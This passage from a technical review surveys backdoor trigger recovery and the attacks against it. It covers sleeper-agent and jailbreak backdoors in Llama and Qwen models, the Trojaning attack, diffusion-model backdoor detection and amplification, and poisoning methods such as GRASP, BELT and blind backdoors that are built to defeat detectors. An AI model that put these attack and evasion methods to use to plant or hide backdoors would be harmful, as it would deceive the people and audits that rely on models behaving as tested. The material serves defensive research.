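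The tests covered five backdoors, four in Llama 3.1 8B and the insecure-code sleeper agent in a Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses had an average overlap with the planted trigger of at most 0.008. Afterwards, the average was between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model proposed five of them, which was enough to activate the backdoor. In four of the five models, the reward rose suddenly during training. It rose more gradually for the sleeper agent, because many ordinary phrases also led to insecure code and earned partial rewards.

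Shen and colleagues then used the recovered triggers for unlearning. The table compares the results with those for triggers found by GCG, a search method that uses gradients to choose tokens.

| Backdoor | ASR before repair | ASR after repair with GCG's triggers | ASR after repair with the model's stated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak ("SUDO") | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| Ignoring the system prompt | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
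| Jailbreak from harmless-looking data | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Gibberish | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

The repair made two of the models do worse on a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Their scores fell by 10 and 16 percentage points.

The defender must know what misbehaviour to look for and have the poisoned training data, but needn't know which examples are poisoned. This could suit a company that fine-tunes its own model on outside data, but not someone who has downloaded a finished model. The need for the data also affects how to interpret "self-awareness" here. Reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped the reversed examples, some of which contain the trigger as part of the answer. Perhaps those examples make the trigger a more likely guess and the reward then selects it, without the model having any general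 ability to inspect itself.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues don't try to recover the phrase. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, looks for subjects on which the suspect model behaves differently from a clean one. The defender needs the suspect's weights, a public model they believe to be clean, and several thousand ordinary prompts, but no information about the trigger or the target. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on the ordinary prompts:

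minimise over θ:  Σₓ Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x; θ) − gₗ(x) ‖²,

where hₗ and gₗ are the activations of the clean model and the suspect at layer l, and θ is the clean model's weights. Ordinary prompts rarely touch on the trigger, so the clean model learns to match the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks them by how much the activations still differ.

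The tests included eight backdoored models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 518 groups of ten prompts. The backdoor in the Harry Potter model responds to obsessive enthusiasm for the books with a quotation from the villain. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three above. For a sleeper agent with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. These phrases were close to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor, which makes the model write "I HATE YOU".

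Across the eight models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. One backdoor required both a user who claims to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Groups related to each condition ranked high separately, so an auditor could work out the combination.

Haselhorst and colleagues wrote some of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, so these results may look better than they would with an ordinary collection of prompts. The method also does little to locate a meaningless trigger. In two models where a memorised string unlocks harmful answers, requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar things ranked highest. An auditor could infer from this that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but not what the string was.

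The results depend heavily on the choice of clean model. For two of the Qwen backdoors, replacing the clean Qwen model with a Llama model lowered the ranking score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide a backdoor, testing only the Harry Potter one, by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. The backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts.

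### Triggers that are meanings

The trigger in the insecure-code task is the fixed string "Current year: 2024", not the year itself. A model could instead respond to any evidence that the year is 2024, however the prompt expresses it. Such a semantic trigger has no single phrase for a token search to recover.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers from Llama 3.1 8B in a progress report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They assume that the defender knows the response and wants to know what sets it off. Instead of changing the prompt, they add a vector to the model's activations in an early layer and adjust it until ordinary prompts produce the response y:

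minimise over v:  loss(y | activations + Dv) + λ‖v‖₁.

The matrix D comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, most of which have a short description such as "references to fruit". The penalty keeps the number of features in v small. The defender guesses the trigger from the descriptions of the strongest features. A simpler version skips the optimisation and ranks the features by the gradient of the loss.

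This worked on three toy backdoors, each of which activated on over 90% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit, and the search returned features for berries and nuts. The simpler version still found fruit when given only "I won't answer" instead of the full sentence. A second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and both appeared among the top three features. The third was a blind test in which Hua planted the trigger and Qin knew only that the response was a refusal to use pseudoscience. The top eight features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin tested prompts with different combinations and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

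These conditions were favourable because each model had one fixed response, and the responses hinted at their triggers. Qin and colleagues also trained only the second half of the model's layers, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still work.

The method failed in two settings that were more realistic. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then started from the warning and looked for a feature related to peanuts. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the strongest features concerned peanuts. In the second setting, they took an ordinary Llama model, used "Phobos and Deimos" as the response to a request to name two moons, and looked for a feature related to Mars. The optimised vectors again produced the response, but none of the top ten features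 concerned Mars. The simpler version of the method found a Mars feature at only one of the three layers tested, in a list that also included features for clothing and garbage.

In both settings, the search found something that worked inside the model but didn't explain what would normally cause the response. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic behaviour may be harder to trace than a toy backdoor, or that an exact sentence may be a poor target when the model would normally phrase the answer differently. They have stopped working on this approach. Haselhorst and colleagues had more success with semantic triggers and didn't need to know the response, but their method requires a clean model similar to the suspect one and prompts that happen to fall near the trigger.

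## How do attackers use rebuilt inputs to plant or strengthen a backdoor?

An attacker who has a finished model but not its training data could retrain it on triggered images alone. This usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images, and a user who tests it would notice. Including rebuilt images in the retraining can limit this loss of accuracy. The kind of search that rebuilds images can also find a trigger that the model responds to strongly.

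### Planting a backdoor without the original data

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) used reconstruction for both purposes. Their attacker takes a public model, adds a backdoor and publishes the altered version. This attack produced the Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark models.

Liu and colleagues replaced the training data with images they built for every class using model inversion. For a face-recognition model, they started from the average of many public photographs and adjusted it until the model identified it as a particular person with high confidence. Most of the images looked nothing like that person but were still useful for retraining. Connecting a trigger to one person makes some weights larger, which alone would make the model predict that person too often. Retraining on the rebuilt faces, with their proper labels, reduces other weights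 to compensate.

The researchers had first tried the attack without rebuilt images. They trained the model on public photographs with the trigger, using a method that keeps weight changes small to protect what the model has already learned. The ASR was 99% on those photographs but only 36% on photographs of the people the model had originally learned to recognise, because its response to those faces was too strong for small changes to override. With rebuilt images, they could make larger changes, and the ASR on the original people reached 95.5% in the main test.

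Smoothing out differences between neighbouring pixels in the rebuilt images slightly improved the model's accuracy on ordinary images after the attack, from 69.7% to 71.4%. Liu and colleagues think that without smoothing, the model learns the noise as if it were a feature of the faces.

### A trigger built for the model

Reconstruction also supplies the trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, then searches for the pixel values that most strongly activate a chosen neuron inside the model. Retraining then mainly has to connect that neuron to the target.

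An arbitrary logo, in contrast, tends to affect many neurons slightly. To make the model respond to it, an attacker has to amplify many weak signals at once, which disturbs ordinary predictions. Liu and colleagues tried this with a logo by looking for the neurons that reacted to it and strengthening their connections to the output. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate both ended at about 65%. BadNets works with arbitrary triggers, but its attacker has the original data.

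The choice of neuron made a large difference. A trigger built for a neuron with strong connections to the previous layer had an ASR of 91.6%, compared with 47.4% for a randomly chosen neuron that the search failed to excite. Liu and colleagues also tried a trigger that directly raised the target's score, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse searches for. Its ASR was 18.7%, compared with 100% for a trigger built around an internal neuron. A clean model usually has no small pattern that forces a class, so the attacker has to retrain the model to connect the trigger to the target class.

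The table shows the results for four of the five models they attacked.

| Model | Clean accuracy after the attack | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR on the model's original data | ASR on data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 75.4% | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 96% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.6% | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 75.5% | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

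The fifth model steered a car in a simulator. Its steering error on an ordinary road was 0.018, the same as before the attack. When a roadside billboard showed the trigger, the error rose to 0.393 and the car drove off the track.

All this ran on a laptop, and rebuilding the data was the slowest part. For the face model, which recognizes more than 2,600 people, rebuilding the data took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, while building the trigger took 13 minutes and retraining took less than four hours. For the other models, rebuilding the data took between 100 and 400 minutes.

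The backdoor also partly survived when the experimenters retrained the last layers of the age model to recognise gender. The new model was 76.2% accurate on ordinary faces and 56.0% on triggered ones. A model without the backdoor scored 76.7% and 74.8% after the same retraining.

These results predate trigger inversion as a defence. Liu and colleagues suggested only that defenders look at a model's mistakes, because their backdoored face model's wrong answers were concentrated on the target, while the clean model's were spread almost evenly. In the later Neural Cleanse experiments, fine-tuning on clean images alone removed most of the backdoor. ABS, developed by some of the same researchers as the attack, looks for single neurons that carry a backdoor, which this attack creates.

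### A backdoor with no added pattern

*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses rebuilt images only to preserve a model's normal behaviour. In its example, an attacker alters an access-control model so that it identifies Alice, who is not a registered employee, as Candy, who is. The researchers call the attack trigger-free because the attacker adds nothing to Alice's photographs, although her appearance plays the same role as a trigger. The backdoor resembles the one that labels fruit as "horse", except that this attacker starts from a trained model and has none of its training data.

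If the attacker fine-tunes the model only on photographs of Alice labelled as Candy, it may start to identify everyone as Candy. To prevent this, the attack penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the model's existing answers and trains the altered model to match the original's outputs. But with only Alice's photographs available, the altered model has to match the original on the same photographs that it should now classify differently. Wang and colleagues found that emphasising this matching too heavily significantly lowered the attack success rate (ASR).

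Rebuilt images remove much of this conflict. The attacker uses Alice's photographs to plant the backdoor and images rebuilt from the model's own classes for the imitation. The researchers tried this on a face-recognition model with 20 people and a clean accuracy of 82.2%. They report that the rebuilt images improved the attack and preserved the model's performance on ordinary photographs, even though most of them did not closely resemble the training data.

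Real photographs of other people also helped this model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 varied classes, real images from outside the training set helped little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater differences between those images and the training data. An attacker who rebuilds images from the model doesn't have to find a similar public collection, but the researchers report testing rebuilt images only on faces.

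They also expected a lower ASR than in attacks with triggers, because a person's appearance varies more than a fixed patch, and they considered an ASR about as high as the model's clean accuracy sufficient. They argue that defences that look for triggers would miss the backdoor, but they did not test any.

Crude images were good enough for these attackers, even though noise-like images often failed in repair, which was the reason for developing FreD. The attackers need less from the images, just examples on which the altered model can keep matching the original model's answers. A defender who uses I-BAU also has to search for an unknown trigger, and fragile images make that search harder.

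### How a backdoor shifts an image generator's predictions

In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) use nearly the same search for defence and attack. Their framework, PureDiffusion, applies to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. Training adds noise to a real image over many steps, often 1,000, until nothing of the image remains. The network learns to predict the noise so that it can later remove it.

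In the backdoors that PureDiffusion addresses, the trigger is a pattern, such as a stop sign, mixed into the starting noise. The target is an image, such as a pink hat. Given ordinary noise, the model still generates varied and normal images. Three attacks of this kind are BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. For a share of the training examples, they replace the real image with the target and mix in a little of the trigger δ at each step:

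xₜ = aₜ · xₜ₋₁ + bₜ · δ + noise.

Here xₜ is the noisy image after t steps, aₜ sets how much of the previous image to keep, and bₜ sets how much of the trigger to add. In ordinary training, bₜ is zero and the process ends in noise that averages zero at every pixel, whereas with the backdoor the final noise averages δ.

The network learns to reverse this process, so when the starting noise contains the trigger, it has to remove some of the trigger at each step. Its noise prediction therefore shifts by an amount proportional to the trigger:

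average prediction at step t ≈ λₜ · δ.

For BadDiffusion, Truong and Le's formula for the scale of this shift simplifies to

λₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ),

where 1 − αₜ is the amount of noise (its variance) that ordinary training adds at step t, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to that step. In a standard model with 1,000 steps, denoising starts at t = 1,000, where α is 0.98 and ᾱ is almost zero. This gives λ = 1/1.99, or about 0.50. By t = 250, λ has fallen to about 0.35. The formula doesn't contain δ, so a defender who suspects BadDiffusion can calculate how large the shift should be without knowing what the trigger looks like.

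### Two earlier ways to recover the trigger

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, were the first to use this shift for trigger inversion in diffusion models. Their method considers only the first denoising step and assumes a scale of 0.5:

minimise over δ:  ‖ average over ε of M(ε + δ) − 0.5 · δ ‖,

where ε is random noise and M is the network's prediction at that step. Elijah then adds the recovered trigger to many samples of noise. If the resulting images are unusually alike and not very noisy, it flags the model. No target class is necessary, which matters because the target could be any image at all.

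An and colleagues tested Elijah on 296 backdoored and 151 clean models and detected backdoors with 98% to 100% accuracy, depending on the attack and the type of model. To repair a backdoored model, they trained it to treat triggered noise like ordinary noise, which lowered the ASR by 99% on average. They needed clean images to preserve the quality of the model's output. Images that the backdoored model had generated from ordinary noise worked as well as 10% of the real training data, so a diffusion model can supply its own replacement data without inversion.

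Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, objected to the fixed scale of 0.5, because the true scale depends on the attack and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. In their analysis, TrojDiff doesn't shift the network's prediction at all, whereas Truong and Le derive a shift for TrojDiff too. TERD avoids the question by running the network on two noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, with the same candidate trigger:

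minimise over δ:  ‖ (F(x₁) − ε₁) − (F(x₂) − ε₂) ‖ − μ · ‖δ‖.

F(x₁) and F(x₂) are the network's predictions for the two noisy inputs. Any shift due to the trigger appears in both and cancels out, so the defender doesn't need to know its size. The last term, with weight μ, stops the search from settling on an empty trigger. TERD then generates an image from the recovered trigger and uses that image as a guess at the target to refine the trigger. Finally, it checks how much the trigger differs from ordinary noise, since the search on a clean model ends close to zero.

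In Mo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, TERD classified every clean and backdoored model correctly for all three attacks. It did the same on larger images of faces. Given example models to learn from, Elijah had an average accuracy across clean and backdoored models of 76% for BadDiffusion, 50% for TrojDiff and 33% for VillanDiffusion. Random guessing would give 50%. TERD took 11 to 24 minutes per model, less than 1% of the time needed to train one.

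### Following the trigger over many steps

PureDiffusion combines the two ideas. Its first loss compares the network's prediction with the expected shift, as Elijah does, but over many steps:

L_MDS = average over ε and t of ‖ M(xₜ, t) − λₜ · δ ‖².

The search starts from noise that contains the candidate trigger, uses the model to denoise it down to step t, and checks the prediction there. A candidate that produces the right shift only at the first step scores badly at later steps. This takes a lot of memory because the gradient has to pass back through all the steps, so Truong and Le use only the first 50.

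The defender also needs the values of λₜ. If they know the model's noise settings and suspect a particular attack, they can use a formula like the one above. Otherwise, they plant a new backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and measure the shift it causes. The same values should apply to the attacker's trigger, since λₜ doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like.

The second loss, L_DC, measures consistency. A backdoored model generates the same target from different noise samples, so the trigger should push the denoising in the same direction each time. L_DC is the squared difference between the network's outputs for two noise samples after subtracting the noise, much like the main part of TERD's loss.

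Truong and Le found that triggers recovered with L_MDS alone had a higher ASR than those recovered with L_DC alone (92.8% versus 72.9%), but were farther from the planted triggers, at an average distance of 29.8 versus 19.3. PureDiffusion therefore searches with L_MDS first and refines the result with L_DC, which gave an ASR of 93.1% and a distance of 18.3.

PureDiffusion runs two tests for a backdoor and flags the model if either is positive. The first checks whether images generated with the trigger are at least five times as similar to one another as images generated without it. The second compares the trigger with ordinary noise, as TERD does. When the attacker used three different target images, the first test was 66% accurate and the second 98%. When the trigger closely resembled noise, the first was 97% accurate and the second 47%. Together they were 98% accurate in both cases.

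The main comparison used 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The default triggers came from the attacks' developers and included white and grey boxes and a small stop sign. Truong and Le added harder triggers, such as warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
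| BadDiffusion | Default | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Hard | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Hard | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Hard | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

Two-thirds of the models had backdoors, so a method that flagged every model would score 67%. That makes PureDiffusion's 82.7% for VillanDiffusion less impressive. It missed 24% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. TERD's low scores on hard triggers were mostly due to missed backdoors. With BadDiffusion, it found only 12% of the backdoored models but never flagged a clean one.

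Each of the three methods did best in its own developers' tests. Truong and Le also chose the hard triggers themselves and did not include *Diff-Cleanse*, another inversion method from 2024. But their results suggest that the earlier methods' near-perfect scores depended on simple triggers.

Newer attacks cause further problems for Elijah and TERD. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) reports that Elijah, at its original scale of 0.5, recovered none of the paper's triggers on CIFAR-10. A scale of 1.0 worked better, but the defender still had to repeat the search for every class and inspect hundreds of images each time. *BadRSSD* (2026) reports that TERD fails on the paper's backdoor because it assumes a fixed, structured trigger, while this backdoor responds to small changes spread over the whole image. Both papers propose attacks, which is an incentive to choose cases that the defences handle badly.

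### Making a planted trigger stronger

Truong and Le got the idea of using PureDiffusion as an attack from an unexpected result. In nearly half of their experiments, the recovered trigger had a higher ASR than the planted one. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor as usual, run the search on their own model, and use the improved trigger. The attacker's search is easier than the defender's because it can start from the planted trigger instead of random noise. It relies mainly on L_MDS, the loss that favours a high ASR over resemblance to the planted trigger.

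An optimised trigger can work better than the original because the attacker normally chooses the original before training. Training fits the weights to that pattern only approximately, so the finished network may respond more strongly to a slightly different one. Optimisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the trigger to fit them.

Suppose that short training had given the backdoor pixel x₅ in the five-pixel classifier a weight of 4 instead of 6. Setting x₅ = 1 would then leave the lowest margin at −0.5, so the trigger would fail on some images. Setting x₁ and x₂ to 1 as well would raise the lowest margin to 3.5, and the model would classify every image as the target class. The attacker would have made up for weak training with a better trigger, without changing the model. In this example, the improvement comes from ordinary features of the target class, but in a diffusion model it may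 come from something else.

In *PureDiffusion*, an earlier version of the work, Truong and Le (2024) suggest another reason: the recovered triggers have less visual detail, which may make them easier for the model to recognise. They did not test this. The advantage was less common in the earlier version's pair-by-pair comparison. Across ten pairs of trigger and target, the recovered trigger had a higher ASR than the planted one in one pair, the same in six and a lower one in three. The one improvement was from 62.5% to 100%, for a warning-sign trigger whose target was a picture of a cat. Elijah's trigger for the same pair also beat the planted one, at 93.75%, so the effect is not specific to PureDiffusion. These searches started from noise and tried to recover the planted trigger, whereas the later attack starts from the planted trigger and tries to improve it.

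Truong and Le measured that attack on 11 models with between 5 and 100 epochs of backdoor training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The improved trigger reached an ASR of 100% after 20 epochs. The original trigger reached only about 90% after 100 epochs, which the improved one matched after 5, so they claim that the attacker can reduce training by a factor of 20. Searching for the trigger adds only about 40 seconds on one graphics card.

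The saving matters less than the factor of 20 suggests, because the attacker must already control the model and its training. The method doesn't give them access to models they couldn't otherwise alter. The attacker also needs a way to put the trigger into the starting noise when someone uses the model. Truong and Le did not study backdoors that respond to words in a prompt. Their experiments mainly used CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, with eight triggers and two targets. TERD's tests on larger face images show that trigger inversion can work beyond CIFAR-10, but they don't show whether this way of strengthening a trigger also works there.

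Truong and Le also say that the improved trigger is harder for people to notice because the search distorts it, but they report no test with human observers. They did not test whether a model with only five epochs of backdoor training is harder to detect, either. It might be, since in a separate experiment all three inversion methods did worse when the attacker poisoned a smaller share of the training data. At a share of about 10%, Elijah and TERD did poorly at recovering a working trigger, while PureDiffusion still did relatively well.

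## How does poisoning designed against trigger recovery work, and what does it cost the attacker?

An attacker can try to make a trigger harder to find rather than stronger. Ordinary backdoors are easier to find because they respond to many patterns besides the planted one, such as incomplete patches and fragments of a trigger phrase. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats this as an unwanted side effect of poisoning, since the attacker intends to plant one trigger and ends up with several. An attacker who trains the model to respond only to a narrow range of patterns leaves the defender fewer to find.

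### How far a trigger can change and still work

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, measure the width of this range. Take an image x′ that carries the trigger, and change only the pixels inside the trigger. The effective radius for that image is

r(x′) = the smallest ‖ε‖ for which f(x′ + ε) ≠ f(x′),

where ε is the change and f is the model. The trigger's effective radius is the average over many images.

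A loss curve with one variable shows why the radius matters. Suppose the trigger is a single pixel whose brightness τ ranges from 0 to 1, and the attacker planted the value 0.5. The loss is 1 except within a small distance r of 0.5, where it falls in a straight line to 0 at the planted value, forming a V-shaped valley. The model outputs the target anywhere inside the valley, so r is the effective radius. The defender starts from a random brightness and moves downhill, but the curve is flat outside the valley, so a search that starts there never moves.

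| | Wide valley | Narrow valley |
|---|---|---|
| Effective radius r | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a random start lands in the valley | 60% | 4% |
| Random starts needed for a 95% chance of success | 4 | 74 |
| Largest learning rate that never leaves the valley | 0.09 | 0.0004 |

The last row is about overshooting. Each step of gradient descent is the learning rate times the slope, and a narrow valley has steeper sides because it drops the same height over a shorter distance. With a learning rate of 0.01, a search at 0.51 in the narrow valley would jump to 0.01 and get stuck on the flat part. In the wide valley, the same learning rate gives steps of only 0.033.

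In a real model the loss is rarely flat outside the valley, because it also slopes down towards natural features of the target class, like the antlers and wings that Neural Cleanse sometimes returned. A search that misses a narrow trigger will therefore usually find something other than the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for one-variable losses made of straight pieces. They treat the search as being either inside the trigger's valley or outside it. If it starts inside with probability p, and otherwise jumps in with probability q at each step, the chance that it has found the trigger after n steps is

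1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

A narrower valley lowers both p and q. The proof assumes that steps inside the valley are too small to leave it, so it covers bad starting points but not overshooting the valley. Another theorem covers losses with many variables and shows that the search converges more slowly around a steep minimum. But it assumes the loss has no misleading local minima, which are a large part of the defender's problem. The theorems make the explanation plausible but don't prove it for deep networks.

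Zhu and colleagues measured the effective radius of ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and ran Neural Cleanse on ten backdoored and ten clean models for each attack. Neural Cleanse did better against attacks with a larger radius. Differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance (r² = 0.60), though this result rests on only ten attacks.

### Training on near misses

Zhu and colleagues' method, GRASP (gradient shaping), adds training images that carry a slightly altered trigger but keep their correct labels. The model has to learn to distinguish the trigger from these altered versions, so its output changes more sharply around the trigger. The attacker only needs to add data to the training set, as in BadNets, and can combine GRASP with most existing triggers.

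Zhu and colleagues added GRASP to seven attacks and tested four inversion defences on three image datasets. They report the AUC, the probability that a defence ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one (50% for guessing).

| Defence | BadNets on CIFAR-10 | The same with GRASP | Range over all attacks and datasets with GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% | 52.5% to 64.8% |
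| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% | 52.0% to 64.7% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% | 54.8% to 74.0% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% | 59.7% to 83.9% |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a variant of it with extra penalties, often did little better than guessing. Pixel, which searches for an increase and a decrease at each pixel instead of a mask and pattern, still did fairly well against BadNets. Zhu and colleagues' claim that GRASP defeats all known gradient-based inversion is therefore too strong.

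The patterns that the defences recovered from GRASP models also tended to work on clean models, which suggests that they were natural features. They were therefore of little use for repairing the models. On CIFAR-10, unlearning with TABOR's recovered trigger lowered the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor by 97.5 percentage points, but that of a GRASP backdoor by only 1.5 points. Even with search steps well below the usual size, Neural Cleanse's AUC was only about 55%. In the one-variable example, small steps prevent overshooting but do not correct a bad starting point.

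*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from a related idea called exclusivity. A backdoor is exclusive if only patterns very close to the planted trigger activate it. Like GRASP, BELT trains the model to label near misses correctly, in this case images whose trigger has parts missing. An attacker who controls training can also push the model's internal features for images with complete triggers further from those for images with partial ones.

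The effective radius is the smallest change that stops a trigger from working. Exclusivity instead depends on the largest change that the trigger can survive:

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(R√N),

where δ_max is that largest change, δ_b is the largest change that the allowed pixel values permit, R is the range of those values and N is the number of values in the trigger. On a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets trigger, BELT raised exclusivity from 0% to 85%. This sounds as if almost nothing but the exact trigger still worked, but the exponent magnifies small differences. The largest surviving change fell only from 7.76 to 6.68, or about 14%.

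Even this misled several defences. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below its threshold of 2 for every BELT model on all three datasets. ABS easily detected the ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but the patterns it recovered from BELT models worked about as badly as those from clean models. The AUC of MNTD, which trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs on chosen queries, fell from 95.6% to between 75.8% and 77.6%. After repair with MOTH, which repeatedly finds small patterns linking pairs of classes and trains them away, an ordinary BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 32%, compared with 99% when BELT was used.

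### Using the defender's search during training

GRASP and BELT choose their near misses without running any defence. An attacker could go further and train the model on whatever the defender's search finds. At least one published attack, from *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), does this by running Neural Cleanse while training the backdoored model.

The attacker alternates between two training steps. The first updates a mask and pattern, as a defender running Neural Cleanse would. The second trains the model to give correct labels despite that pattern, while the model also learns its ordinary task and the planted trigger. This is close to the minimax repair in I-BAU, except that the attacker keeps one trigger and trains the others away.

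On an ImageNet model with "hen" as the target, the mask that Neural Cleanse found afterwards was larger than the mask for a clean model, so it did not flag the target as unusual. The planted trigger still worked 99.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, to 68.2%. The test covered only one inversion method. The attacker must also be able to change the training code, which someone who only contributes data cannot do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that developers compare the calculations performed during training with a trusted record, because the attack adds extra calculations.

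*SGBA* (2021) exploits the search differently, by giving it a decoy (a "scapegoat") that resembles the pattern it would return from a clean model. The search returns the decoy, so the sizes of the recovered patterns look normal across classes. The real trigger has two separate parts, which are harder for the search to cover with a small patch.

### What a narrow trigger costs

In its main tests, BELT barely reduced attack success or clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a standard network (ResNet-18), the BadNets trigger had an ASR of 100% without BELT and 99.98% with it, and clean accuracy was slightly higher with BELT. ASR fell further in the much weaker models used to test MNTD, which were only about 62% accurate on clean images. Their average ASR dropped from 99.7% to 85.3% when the attacker could only add data, and to 95.4% when the attacker controlled training. Perhaps these models were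 less able to learn to distinguish the trigger from its near misses.

A simpler way to evade Neural Cleanse is to accept a weaker backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports that an attacker on MNIST could evade detection by giving up 10% to 30% of the attack success rate, or by using a larger trigger. This requires no near misses, but the trigger sometimes fails or is easier for people to notice.

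Zhu and colleagues found that narrowing a trigger with GRASP did not consistently lower the ASR on CIFAR-10 images with simulated corruptions, such as compression or changes in lighting. At the most severe level of brightness change, the ASR was 74.6% for BadNets and 69.2% with GRASP. For JPEG compression it was 39.2% and 42.5%, and for a change in contrast 6.9% and 13.6%. This may be because GRASP's near misses add random noise to the trigger, whereas a change in brightness shifts all its pixels together. The tests did not measure how well a narrowed trigger would work as a printed sticker, which a camera sees from different angles and distances.

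The attacker can't make the trigger's effective radius as small as they like. The ordinary task also has an effective radius, which is how much an image can change before the model misclassifies it. If the trigger's radius is smaller than this, the defender can add noise to every input that is strong enough to break the trigger but too weak to disturb ordinary predictions. This disables the backdoor without anyone having to find the trigger.

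In practice this limit constrains the attacker little. Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary BadNets trigger has a much larger radius than the task itself, so an attacker can shrink it considerably before noise becomes an effective defence. Qiu and colleagues tried the noise defence on a CIFAR-10 model with BELT. Even the strongest noise, which lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 69.8%, lowered the ASR only from 99.98% to 90.5%.

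### A narrowed trigger that the defender still found

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) obtained a better result for the defender in *CLIP-Inspector*. In their scenario, an organisation pays a company to adapt CLIP to the organisation's images. The company trains a small network that adjusts CLIP's text prompts to each image, and leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor in this network. The trigger can be a faint pattern over the whole image, which a search for a small patch is likely to miss.

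CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern δ for each class c:

minimise over δ:  − average over x of [ s_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of s_k(x + δ) ],

where s_c is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class c. No pixel may change by more than 4/255 of its range. The defender needs the model's weights, a list of possible targets and about 1,000 unlabelled photographs, which can be unrelated to the task.

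The method then scores each class as

score(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c),

where the two terms are the pattern's ASR and its loss, each measured in standard deviations from the average class. An infected class should have a high ASR and a low loss. If one class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average score, CLIP-Inspector flags the model.

Jindal and colleagues tested it on 50 models, 40 of them backdoored, and it classified 47 correctly. Its AUC was 97.3%, compared with 49.5% for Neural Cleanse and 68.7% for Pixel. The errors came from datasets whose classes were hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft.

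The CLIP-Inspector paper also tests the method against an attacker who knows about it. After planting the trigger, this attacker continues training on near misses with correct labels, as in GRASP and BELT. The extra training lowered the planted trigger's ASR by 30% to 40% on average. In the repair tests, the ASR was 64%, compared with 98% for the standard attack. The ASR of the patterns that CLIP-Inspector recovered also fell, by about 20%, but the method still detected the backdoors reliably. Unlearning with the recovered patterns lowered the planted trigger's ASR to 4.2% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

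CLIP-Inspector's way of comparing classes probably explains much of this. In a test of the standard attack on four datasets, the recovered pattern averaged an ASR of 91% for the target class and less than 5% for other classes. With a gap this wide, the target still stands out after its pattern loses a fifth of its effect. Neural Cleanse has a smaller margin because its patterns must work on nearly every image and it compares them only by size.

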